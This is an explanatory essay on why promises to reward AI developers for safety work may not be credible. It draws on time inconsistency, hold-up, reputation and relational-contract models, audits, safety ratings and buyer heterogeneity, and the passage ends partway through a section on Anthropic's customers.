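# The credibility of promises to reward safe AI developers

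## What it means to promise a reward for safety

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) choose how much to spend on making it safe. They can test a model for longer before release, pay outsiders to look for its weaknesses, leave out a feature that criminals could misuse, or postpone a launch. A promise to reward safety is an offer to compensate the developer after it has spent the money, so the offer's value depends on whether the promiser will want to keep the promise once the work is done.

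Several groups can make such an offer, each in its own currency:

- Business customers can pay a higher price, or buy from the careful firm and not from its rival. That extra price or business is the developer's safety premium.
- Government buyers can do the same, and can write the terms into a procurement contract.
- Regulators and legislators can offer lighter oversight, quicker approval, or legal protection if something goes wrong.
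- The public can offer goodwill, which reaches the firm through purchases, votes and willingness to work there.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, sort the ordinary incentives for product safety into market forces, liability law and regulation. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, thought all of these looked weaker for AI companies than for firms in other industries. They also warned that a developer may never recover the cost of care through extra sales or avoided lawsuits, especially if care means losing the lead to a faster competitor. (They concede that being first is not always an advantage. Where it isn't, safety is cheaper.)

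### Private safety, public safety, and who can see either

A self-interested buyer has a reason to pay only for private safety, meaning safety that benefits the buyer, such as fewer data leaks or faulty outputs. Public safety mostly benefits people who are not party to the sale, for instance by lowering the risk of a large cyberattack. The same work can provide both. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. In other cases the buyer gets almost none of the benefit. When a court system buys software to assess defendants before trial, for example, the defendants suffer if the software is biased.

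Buyers can rarely observe even that part. Few airline passengers could judge the software that flies the plane, and a large neural network is even harder to inspect, because its makers struggle to explain why it produces a given output. Customers can wait to see which products fail, but this works tolerably only for frequent, visible faults. It works very badly for rare disasters, because years without an accident may reflect good safety work or good luck. Askell and colleagues add that developers and regulators have much the same trouble measuring risk. Their point about rare disasters still holds, although they were writing before chatbots became a mass product.

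A promised reward is weaker when safety work is hard to observe, because a developer can claim work it never did, and a buyer can refuse to pay by saying that good work fell short.

### A worked example

In the simplest case, everyone can see the safety work. The buyer promises a reward, and the developer decides whether to spend money on safety. Once the developer has spent it, the buyer decides whether to pay. Suppose the work costs the developer 10, the promised reward is 15, and the buyer gains 20 from the work whether or not it pays, for example because the improvement goes into a model the buyer already uses.

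| What happens | Developer's net result | Buyer's net result |
|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 0 | 0 |
| Safety work, and the buyer pays | +5 | +5 |
| Safety work, and the buyer does not pay | −10 | +20 |

Both sides would be better off with a kept promise than with no safety work. But the buyer decides whether to pay after the developer has spent 10 on safety. The buyer ends up with 5 if it pays and 20 if it doesn't, so a buyer with nothing else at stake keeps its money. A developer who foresees this does not invest, and the two sides miss out on a joint gain of 10.

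Real promisers do sometimes pay. If the chance of payment is p, the developer expects p × 15 in return for a certain cost of 10, so p has to be at least two thirds. More generally, for a cost C and a promised reward R:

p × R ≥ C, or p ≥ C / R

The ratio C / R is the break-even probability of payment, the lowest chance of receiving the reward that makes the investment worthwhile. The rule assumes that money next year is worth as much as money today and that the developer doesn't mind risk. A firm that is cautious or short of cash would want a higher probability.

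With a larger reward, the developer can accept a lower chance of being paid, but the buyer has more reason to default. Raising the reward from 15 to 18 lowers the required chance from two thirds to about 56 percent, and it raises what the buyer saves by defaulting from 15 to 18. A buyer who means to pay will not offer more than the 20 it gains, and even at 20 the developer needs a 50 percent chance of being paid. A fallback customer would also lower the required chance. If the developer could sell the same work elsewhere for 4 after a default, the chance it needs at the original reward of 15 would drop from two thirds to six elevenths, about 55 percent.

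A commitment, meaning an arrangement that makes it costly or impossible to break a promise later, would solve this problem. If defaulting would cost the buyer more than 15, for example through a court judgment or a forfeited deposit, then paying is cheaper and the developer can safely invest. The buyer also has good reason to want the commitment, since it ends up with 5 instead of nothing.

### Time inconsistency

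The general version of the problem comes from macroeconomics, where it is called time inconsistency. A promise is time-inconsistent when it is best to make now but its maker will prefer to break it once others have acted on it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain this with a two-period example. Citizens make decisions in the first period, partly based on what they expect the government to do in the second. The government would take account of its later policy's effect on those decisions if it could fix the policy in advance, but if it waits until the second period, it will ignore this effect because citizens have already decided.

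The algebra for the two governments differs by one term, which is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision multiplied by the value of that decision to society. They choose the same policy only when this term is zero. In the safety example, this term is the only reason for the reward. The buyer's payment of 15 is useful only for influencing the developer's decision, and the developer has already made that decision by the time the payment is due.

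Kydland and Prescott's first example, the patent, is very close to a safety reward. Once an inventor has spent the money and the product exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but an inventor who expects that policy has little reason to invent. Their second example is a government that tries to keep people from building houses on a flood plain by threatening never to pay for flood defences there. Once the houses are standing, the defences are worth their cost. People know this, so they build the houses, and the army engineers then build dams and levees to protect them.

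In Kydland and Prescott's theory, even a far-sighted government that shares its citizens' aims can go back on its plan, because at that moment doing so is better for the public. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004), an account of the work behind their Nobel prize in economics, stresses that the result needs no conflict of aims between the government and its citizens. This weakens the hope that a well-meaning regulator will keep promises that a profit-seeking customer, like the one in the worked example, would break for its own gain.

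The argument depends on developers having some foresight. Developers who believed every promise would invest, at least the first time. But the problem can arise even if they can't predict policy exactly. Kydland and Prescott require only that people have some idea of how policymakers' decisions will change with circumstances. They proposed binding governments with rules that are hard to alter, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to research they began.

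### Hold-up

Economists who study private contracts call a similar problem hold-up, in which one side pays less than it promised after the other has made an investment it cannot recover. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of an owner who installs a printing press for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 in running costs. After installation, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. The first publisher can now claim that business is bad and cut the rate to just above $3,500, and the owner does better to accept than to leave. The owner can therefore lose up to $2,000 a day once the press is installed. With no second publisher, the possible loss rises to $3,000 a day, because the press would earn only $1,000 a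 day above its running costs if the owner moved it.

How much a developer risks by relying on a promised reward depends on who else would pay for the safety work. If one bank refuses to pay for a security feature that any bank would want, the developer can sell it to another. Tests built around one hospital's record system have no other buyer. Developers are most exposed when their work protects the public, because most of the people who benefit were never customers, and there may be no other payer whose offer would set a minimum price.

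Che and Sákovics write in *The Hold-up Problem* that hold-up is especially hard to overcome when an investment is worth more inside a particular relationship than outside it, and when it is unverifiable, so that the parties cannot write a contract on it directly. A good deal of safety effort is unverifiable. For example, it is easy to count the hours a developer spent on testing but hard to verify how carefully the testers looked.

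Klein and colleagues discuss three remedies. The two sides can merge, so that nobody is left to cheat. They can sign a detailed contract and rely on the courts, though they must then spell out contingencies and pay for litigation. Or they can rely on the threat of lost future business, which works only if that business is worth more than the money saved by defaulting. A merger is hardly an option between an AI developer and the general public, so they have to rely mainly on contracts and future dealings. Either side can exploit the other. The press owner can threaten to pull out the machine and demand a higher rate, and an AI supplier could do much the same to a customer who has come to depend on it.

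The two-stage example probably overstates the problem for long relationships. Developers seldom spend on safety just once, and they can spend more as they negotiate. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics model parties who can keep investing until they agree on terms. They find that hold-up need not lead to underinvestment if both parties are patient enough, though that is a lot to require of a firm in a race.

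### Rewards in models of an AI race

Writing on AI has discussed rewards mainly as a way to slow a race to cut corners on safety. Askell and colleagues suggest incentives that include praise and criticism, economic rewards from governments, philanthropists or consumers, legal penalties, and privileges particular to the field, such as early access to the newest computing power. They also note that an actor might create an incentive for itself as a commitment device. Trust is central to their analysis, but they focus on whether developers trust each other to be careful, and do not ask whether those who offer a reward will deliver it.

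Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model such a race mathematically in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. Developers compete in pairs for a large prize, about 100 steps away in their main runs. In each round a developer can play safe, which costs something and moves it forward at speed 1, or play unsafe, which is free and moves it at a higher speed s. Along the way, the two split a small income in proportion to their speeds. If a developer wins by playing unsafe, there is a probability r that a disaster wipes out its gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

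With s at 1.5, developers settle on safety unaided when r is above roughly 0.78. Below 0.33, speed is worth the risk even for the group as a whole. In between, all would do better if all were safe, yet each gains by cutting corners, and this is where a reward could help. (The disaster hurts only the developer who took the risk. Harm to outsiders, the core of public safety, does not enter the sums, so the range in which society would want more caution is likely to be wider than the model implies.)

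The rewarder in this model is a rival developer. It always plays safe, and when it sees its competitor play safe it speeds that competitor up in the next round, at some cost to its own speed. Han and colleagues have in mind help such as shared knowledge or staff. If the boost is g and its cost to the giver is k, then for a large enough prize rewarders are more likely to displace corner-cutters than the reverse when:

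r > 1 − (1 + g − k) / (3s)

When a reward gives the recipient a boost of 3 and takes 1.5 from the giver, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. In simulations with those values and a risk of 0.75, unsafe play was rarer under rewards than under punishment. Across most of the middle range, though, punishment worked at least as well, and rewards did better only when they took a lot from the giver and gave far more to the recipient. The advantage of rewards was that, unlike strong punishment, they did not suppress fast development where the risk was low and speed was worth having. Rewarding careful developers can therefore raise both speed and safety in some conditions, according to the paper.

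In this model, rewarders observe every safe act without error and automatically reward it. No strategy lets them promise help and then withhold it. If they rewarded safe acts in only half the rounds, much of the benefit would be lost. As a rough adjustment, halving the net boost in the formula moves the threshold from 0.44 back up to about 0.61.

In the results, a safe developer who never rewards anyone always does better than one who does, because it accepts the boost, wins the whole prize and gives nothing back. Rewarders therefore stay rare. They help safe developers spread, then lose out to them. The corner-cutters then return and the cycle repeats. When Han and colleagues let developers punish as well as reward, punishers tended to replace rewarders.

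In a companion model, it is the developers who break promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can choose whether to pledge safe conduct to each other. A pledge binds only if both sides make it. Developers who don't pledge may take risks freely, while those who pledge and then act unsafely are slowed down, either by their partner or by an outside institution. The option to pledge reduced unsafe conduct where the danger was moderate and didn't discourage useful risk-taking where the danger was low. But when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers pledged and acted unsafely anyway. It seems reasonable to expect that some customers and governments will likewise promise a reward with no intention of giving it if they lose little by withholding it.

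## How repeat purchases can sustain a safety premium

The buyer in the worked example kept its money because it expected to deal with the developer only once. Most AI customers buy repeatedly, by renewing subscriptions or paying each time they use a model, so either side can punish a broken promise by refusing to deal again. Economists have worked out when that threat is strong enough to deter cheating, mostly for cases where the seller is tempted to charge for a carefully made product and secretly deliver a carelessly made one.

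### Why an honest seller must earn more than its costs

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market where no court enforces promises and sellers place no value on honesty. Buyers can't judge quality before they buy. But if a seller cheats one buyer, all the others know by the next period, and no buyer ever pays that seller for high quality again.

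Klein and Leffler show that the loss of customers isn't enough of a punishment in an ordinary competitive market, because the price falls until it just covers the cost of a good product. A seller who earns nothing above its costs loses nothing when its customers leave, so it cheats. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the quality they can check in advance, so nobody makes the better product.

A price above cost discourages the seller from cheating on quality, because the seller then has future profits to lose. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to "protection money". Buyers therefore have reason to be suspicious of a bargain, since a seller with a thin margin loses little by cheating.

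High margins would normally attract new sellers, and competition would drive the margins down. But sellers can't compete by cutting the price, because buyers would take a lower price as a sign of cheating. Klein and Leffler expect them to compete by spending on things that lose their value when customers leave, such as brand advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop. A seller that cheats loses this money, as it would a deposit. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) argues that the premium also repays sellers for building a reputation. A new seller has to offer good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn to trust it. The premium it earns later only makes up for these early losses, though it looks like excess profit when viewed on its own.

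### The condition, step by step

Suppose a developer sells to the same customers every period. Its choice depends on four numbers:

- m is its margin per period, after paying for the safety work.
- s is what it saves in one period by cutting safety.
- q is the chance per period that buyers find out about a cut, in which case they leave for good.
- d is the weight it puts on next period's profit. If money next period is worth 95 percent of money today, and the developer has a 95 percent chance of still being in business, d is about 0.9.

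A developer that always stays careful earns m in every period. Counted in today's money, this is worth

V = m + dm + d²m + … = m / (1 − d)

Now suppose it cuts safety for one period and plans to be careful afterwards. It earns m + s straight away. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and it carries on as before from the next period. With probability q buyers find out, and it earns nothing more. Cutting safety is therefore worth

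m + s + d(1 − q)V

Staying careful is worth m + dV. The developer stays careful if this is at least as much, and after cancelling the common terms that means

dqV ≥ s

The left side is the future profit the developer can expect to lose by cutting safety, and the right side is the saving. Replacing V with m / (1 − d) gives the margin the developer needs:

m ≥ s(1 − d) / (dq)

A developer that planned to cut safety in every period, and not just once, would face the same condition.

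With s = 10 and d = 0.9, the margin has to be at least 1.1 if buyers always find out, and 11.1 if they find out one time in ten. The table gives the required margin for other values, with s still at 10.

| Chance that buyers find out | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| 1% | 52.6 | 111.1 | 250.0 |

An early version of Shapiro's article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), contains an equivalent formula with an interest rate in place of d. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to detect even after using a product.

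### Delays, false alarms and last periods

Slow discovery, like unlikely discovery, raises the margin a developer needs. If buyers always discover cheating, but only after five periods, the developer can cheat for five periods before it loses anything, and the margin it needs rises from 1.1 to 6.9. With a ten-period delay, the margin rises to 18.7.

The condition also assumes that buyers never blame a careful developer. They easily could when disasters are rare, since a careful developer can have bad luck. Suppose buyers find out about a real cut in safety 10 percent of the time, but in 5 percent of periods they wrongly conclude that a careful developer has cheated and leave. Being careful then does less to keep buyers, and future business is worth less because the developer may lose it anyway. The required margin rises from 11.1 to about 32. So a noisy source of information can weaken the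 incentive to be careful even if it catches some cheats.

Growth works the other way. Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting more demand needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business at stake. If sales, and with them m and s, grow by 5 percent each period, the required margin at certain discovery falls from 1.1 to about 0.6. This should help in a market expanding as fast as AI, as long as the developer expects to share in the growth. (Both d and s also change over the business cycle.)

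Klein and Leffler's mechanism breaks down if everyone knows when the firm will stop trading. In the last period it has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for quality in that period, so the firm has no future premium to protect in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. An uncertain end date does less harm because the chance of closure only lowers d. Few AI developers have a known closing date, but a developer that believes the next model will decide the race, and that the winner won't need to please its customers, is in much the same position as a firm in its last period.

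Buyers also have to know whom to punish. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers can identify the maker of each product and that a disgraced firm can't return under a new name. If buyers can't tell which firm made a faulty product, they lose trust in the whole industry, and the firm that cheated bears only part of the loss. Customers could easily be in this position when they use an application without knowing which company's model runs inside it.

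A legal minimum standard lowers the required margin. In Shapiro's model, a seller that cheats saves the difference in cost between the promised product and the worst one it can sell. If the law already requires work costing 6 of the 10, the seller can save only 4 by cheating, and at a 10 percent chance of discovery the required margin falls from 11.1 to 4.4. The drawback is that some customers would have preferred a cheaper product below the standard.

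### Whether buyers want to pay

This mechanism disciplines the seller, but the model assumes that buyers are willing to pay the premium. Klein and Leffler recognise that the necessary premium may be more than the better product is worth to buyers, in which case nobody supplies that product. They expect premiums to survive where more of a poor product is a bad substitute for a good one, as with drugs.

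Suppose the safety work costs 10 in every period and is worth 20 to the buyer. The buyer will pay at most 20 extra, so the developer's margin is at most 10. With d at 0.9, that margin is enough to keep the developer from cutting the safety work only if buyers have at least an 11 percent chance of finding out. If the chance is 10 percent, the developer needs a margin of 11.1, so careful products won't be sold, even though the safety work is worth twice what it costs.

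The total benefit may stay at 20 while part of it goes to people outside the sale. If the buyer receives 12, the largest possible margin is 2, and buyers must detect a cut in safety work at least 56 percent of the time. If the buyer receives 8, the buyer's benefit is less than the cost of the work and no amount of transparency will help, which is usually the case with public safety.

Punishment also depends on the buyer's self-interest. A customer who learns that a supplier has stopped protecting the customer's data leaves to get a better product. But a court that learns that a supplier has stopped checking its software for bias against defendants may have no selfish reason to leave, and changing suppliers costs money. Buyers could therefore know that a supplier has stopped protecting the public and still not punish it.

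The margin m doesn't have to come from a safety premium. A developer that earns a lot because its model is unusually capable has a lot to lose, so it could be kept careful without a premium if its customers would leave over a safety failure. But these customers are also the least likely to leave, because the alternatives are worse. If half of them stay after a discovery, the developer loses only half its margin, so the margin must be twice as large to keep it careful. The argument works best where the same engineering protects both customers and outsiders, because customers who leave to protect themselves then also punish safety cuts that would have hurt others.

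### When a buyer's own promise can hold

Repeat dealings can also give a buyer a reason to pay a promised bonus for good safety work. Economists call an informal agreement that rests on the value of future dealings a relational contract. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) study these agreements in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. The two sides can base a bonus on results that both can see but neither could prove in court. This suits safety work, much of which a court could not verify.

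In their model, a party that breaks its word is never trusted again. The buyer therefore pays as long as defaulting would save it no more than the present value of the trust it would lose.

Suppose the worked example repeats every period. The buyer promises 15 for work worth 20 to it, so it gains 5 each time it keeps its word. If it defaults it saves 15 today, and the developer never does such work for it again. The buyer pays if

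15 ≤ 5 × d / (1 − d)

where d is now the buyer's weight on the next period. This holds when d is at least 0.75. More generally, for a reward R and a benefit to the buyer B, the promise is self-enforcing if d ≥ R / B. A higher reward needs a more patient buyer: at 18, d must be at least 0.9. The lowest reward the developer would accept is its cost of 10, so if d is below 0.5 no promise can work.

AI buyers may not have enough reason to pay a safety premium even when the safety work benefits them. A firm that expects to switch to whichever model is best in six months places little value on its relationship with its current supplier. When the safety work mostly benefits outsiders, B is smaller than R and the buyer has no relationship worth protecting.

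How much a buyer gains by defaulting also depends on who controls the finished product. Baker and colleagues compare a buyer who already owns the product with one who has to obtain it from the supplier. The owner can default and keep the product, which saves the full 15. The other buyer has to bargain for it after defaulting, and Baker and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. If the product is worth 20 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else, they settle on a price of 10, so defaulting saves only 5. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has this kind of protection because it can switch a feature off, but it loses that protection if it hands over a copy of the model.

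Control by the supplier also has a drawback, because it encourages the supplier to spend effort making the product more attractive to other customers just to improve its bargaining position. A developer might polish a feature that any customer would want and neglect the dull tests that one hospital needs. Baker and colleagues also find that a tolerable fallback can destroy a better arrangement. If the two sides could do fairly well without trust, neither loses much by breaking its word, so they may stop keeping the promise.

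### Disclosure and the case for market governance

Of the four numbers in the condition, the easiest for outsiders to change is q, the chance that a cut in safety reaches somebody who can penalise the developer for it. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) make the broadest case for raising it in *AI Governance through Markets*. They argue that market mechanisms should be a key part of AI governance, and they examine insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence, the checks that investors make before they commit money. Standardised disclosure would support all four and raise q, because insurers, customers and investors could compare developers on the same terms.

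Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces are enough. They acknowledge that prices don't reflect some harms and that companies may engage in safety-washing by advertising precautions they don't take.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons to think these limits are serious. It applies a classic argument about hidden quality: if buyers can't tell well-governed models from badly governed ones, they pay less for governance, and badly governed models fill the market. Uncertain buyers also turn to large incumbents because they can at least see a company's size. Careful small developers could then lose business to big ones that are no safer.

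Better information should ease both of those problems. It would do less about the one that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) stresses: private incentives favour speed, while the market undervalues checking what AI systems do and puts no price on the risk that builds up in the meantime. The paper proposes making developers of more autonomous systems post financial guarantees in proportion to the harm they could cause. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) supports market methods but shows how narrow the effect of each can be. It argues that insurance may reduce harm to users but gives developers no reason to build models that use less energy.

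Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* raises the political objection that industry self-regulation, which has little enforcement behind it apart from damage to reputation, can weaken support for binding rules by creating an appearance of accountability. If so, a voluntary disclosure scheme could raise q a little but prevent a legal minimum that would have lowered s by more. This is a fair objection to schemes that companies run themselves, but it has less force against disclosure required by law or audits by people the company doesn't control.

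### Audits and certificates

Even honest published information has limits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. Public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose that independent auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

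In the model, an audit can greatly reduce the required margin. Suppose customers acting alone would discover a cut 10 percent of the time, and an audit in each period would independently catch half of all cuts. The combined chance of discovery is 55 percent, and the required margin falls from 11.1 to 2.0. Customers as a group would gain from paying for the audit if it cost less than about 9 per period, but each would prefer that the others pay.

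It is doubtful that present audits catch anything like half of all cuts. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They put the best current practice at the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors have more access to confidential material and examine the whole company. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

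The first level leaves a developer obvious room to cheat. Companies that grant access to confidential information can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the firms they inspect.

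A certificate turns an audit into something a customer can use without reading the report. That is convenient, but the customer needs to know what the certificate covers. An assurance level measures how thoroughly the auditor checked, so a high level is compatible with a poor verdict on the company. Certificates also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the model or the surrounding software changes, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop holding. (Some certificates also earn legal protection, which gives developers a separate reason to want them.)

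### Public safety ratings

Ratings are cheaper and reach more people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, which ran to June 3, and the institute averaged their marks. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, says it wants to create reputational pressure. The table compares the results with those in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer. An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

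| Developer | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI in 2025) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not listed | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not listed | 0.33 | F |

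Small changes mean little because each score is an average of a few people's judgements. Large gaps are more informative, and a buyer who cared about safety could use them to choose between Anthropic and xAI. But the index covers a company's policies and openness as well as its technical work, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. A rating based on public material and companies' own answers is good at revealing public conduct, but it is much less likely to reveal that a developer has quietly shortened its tests.

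In the Future of Life Institute's table, the best grade for current harms is a B-, while the best for existential safety, which concerns catastrophic loss of control, is a D+. This fits the view that buyers pay mainly for safety that benefits them privately rather than the public as a whole, though existential safety may also just be harder to achieve.

One finding comes close to a test of the reputation model. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The changes were public, so q was close to 1 for them. The companies went ahead anyway, which suggests they did not expect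 to lose much business over it. The reviewers objected to the changes, but the four companies still hold the top four places, since a rating compares each developer with rivals that may have promised less.

The index contains no prices or sales, so it can't show whether a good grade wins customers. Finding out would require data on what customers did after a rating changed or an incident became public. It would also require separating safety from capability, since the developers with the best grades may also have the models that customers want most. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson 1983) models a market in which buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use. Good firms in that market end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. A safety premium in AI could also take the form of more customers, with careful and careless developers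 charging the same, so prices alone could mislead. Between the winter edition of the index and the latest one, in summer, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. If business customers use the ratings, contract renewals should have fallen at xAI and risen at Meta.

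## How differences between AI buyers change the result

The buyer in the earlier examples put a single value on safety. Real customers disagree about what safety is worth, and a developer's choice depends on how many of them would pay enough to cover its costs. The average value customers place on safety can therefore be a poor guide to what developers build.

### One hundred buyers

Suppose 100 customers each want one copy of an AI model, and competing developers sell an ordinary version at cost. A safer version costs 10 more per copy to produce, plus a fixed 400 each period, for instance to pay a team that looks for the model's weaknesses. Thirty customers would pay up to 25 extra for the safer version, and the other 70 would pay up to 4 extra.

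A developer that makes the safer version can charge the 30 buyers a safety premium of 25. After the unit cost of 10, it keeps 15 on each sale, or 450 in total, which covers the fixed cost of 400 and leaves 50. It doesn't sell the safer version to the other 70 buyers, because they would pay a premium of only 4, so 70 units stay unsafe.

If only 25 buyers care, the developer can earn at most 375, which is less than 400. So no one offers the safer version, even though each of the 25 would pay far more than the unit cost. The table adds two other markets with the same costs.

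| What the 100 buyers would pay for safety | Average | Most a safe developer can earn before the fixed 400 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 would pay 25, 70 would pay 4 | 10.3 | 450 | 30 safe units |
| 25 would pay 25, 75 would pay 4 | 9.25 | 375 | No safe units |
| All would pay 10.3 | 10.3 | 30 | No safe units |
| 20 would pay 35, 80 would pay nothing | 7 | 500 | 20 safe units |

The market with the lowest average gets a safe product, while a market with the same average as the first market gets none. An opinion poll that reports only average concern would not show this. If the 70 indifferent buyers came to value safety at 8 instead of 4, the average would rise from 10.3 to 13.1, but the result would not change because 8 is still below the unit cost. But if four of the 30 keen buyers left, the developer would earn only 390 and have to withdraw the product.

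The safe developer's profit is also too small to deter it from cheating. It earns 50 per period, so with the weight on next period's profit at 0.9, as in the repeat-purchase examples, all its future profits are worth 450 today. Secretly dropping the safety work for one period would save it 700 (300 in unit costs and 400 in fixed costs), so it would cheat even if buyers were certain to find out. If buyers could see the fixed spending, the developer could secretly save only the 300, and a two-thirds chance of discovery would be enough to deter it.

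The 70 unsafe units may matter more to people outside the sale than the 30 safe ones. Suppose each safe unit spares outsiders harm worth 8. Once a developer has paid the fixed cost, making each of the other 70 units safe would cost 10 and bring a total benefit of 12, but the buyer would pay only for their own benefit of 4. The problem is worse when the danger is deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can choose which model to use, so selling safe units to 30 careful customers gives the public little protection as long as an equally capable unsafe version is on sale.

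### How sellers respond to a divided market

In the example, the 70 go without safety because it costs more than they would pay. Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen's 1978 article *Monopoly and Product Quality* shows that a seller with market power may withhold quality even from buyers who would pay its full cost. The seller does this to keep customers who would pay more for higher quality from switching to the basic version.

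Suppose one developer sells both versions without rivals, and could add the safety features to the basic version at no cost. It could then charge each of the 70 another 4, a gain of 280. But the 30 keen buyers could now get the same features for an extra 4, so the developer could no longer charge them an extra 25. It would lose 21 on each, or 630 in total, so it keeps the features out of the basic version. In Mussa and Rosen's model, the buyers who value quality most get the right amount, and everyone else gets too little or buys nothing. A developer in this position would have reason to reserve a security feature for its business plan even if it could switch the feature on for every user. Competition limits this, since a rival could offer the 70 a basic version that includes the features.

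But competition can also keep the market divided. In Avner Shaked and John Sutton's 1982 article *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose their quality, then set prices. Two firms with identical products would undercut each other until neither made a profit, so they choose different qualities. When buyers' incomes vary moderately, exactly two firms stay in the market, and one sells the lower-quality product even though better quality would cost it nothing extra.

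When buyers differ, one careful developer's success may not make its rivals more careful. In the 100-buyer example, a second safe developer would at best split the 30 keen customers with the first. Each would earn 225, too little to cover the fixed cost. The first developer's success therefore gives rivals a reason to concentrate on the other 70 buyers.

Some safety work can't differ between customers because the developer trains it into a model that everybody uses. Michael Spence's 1975 article *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* fits this case better. A seller with one version and one price considers how much more it could charge without losing sales. That depends on the marginal buyer, the one closest to leaving, whereas society's gain depends on all the buyers.

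Suppose a developer already sells one model to 100 customers and makes enough on each that it wants to keep them all. A safety improvement would be worth 4 to each of 70 customers and 25 to each of the other 30, or 1,030 in total. It would cost the developer 6 per unit, or 600 in total, with no fixed cost. If every customer would leave once the price rose by more than the improvement was worth to them, the developer could raise its price by only 4 before it started losing the 70, so it would leave the improvement out. If instead the 70 depended on the model and only the 30 were thinking of leaving, the developer would base its decision on the 25 that the improvement is worth to each of the 30. It would then add the improvement even at a cost of 12 per unit, which is more than the average customer's value of 10.3. Spence's seller can therefore provide too little safety or too much, and a safety-minded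 customer has the most influence when it is ready to switch to another developer.

All three of these models treat quality as something the buyer enjoys. *Retailing Public Goods* (Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, 2007) instead covers firms that sell a public good together with an ordinary product, as a developer would if it charged extra for protecting the public. Some customers care about the public good and will pay for it. But in the model, firms supply no more of it than the same customers would have funded through voluntary donations. That is too little, because each customer would rather let others pay.

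Suppose each safe unit is worth 1 to each of the 30 people who care about safety, whoever buys it, and its safety costs the buyer 10. Together the 30 people gain 30 from each safe unit, but the buyer personally gains only 1, so nobody pays the 10. A single buyer acting for all 30 would count the full gain of 30 and pay.

A developer that values safety for its own sake could fill part of the gap. In the market with 25 keen buyers, it would have to absorb a loss of only 25 per period. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. But such a company still needs customers, and The New Republic (2026) reported that the same prospectus warns that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

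### Who the buyers are

Anthropic has many individual subscribers as well as large customers, and these groups have different reasons to pay for safety. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

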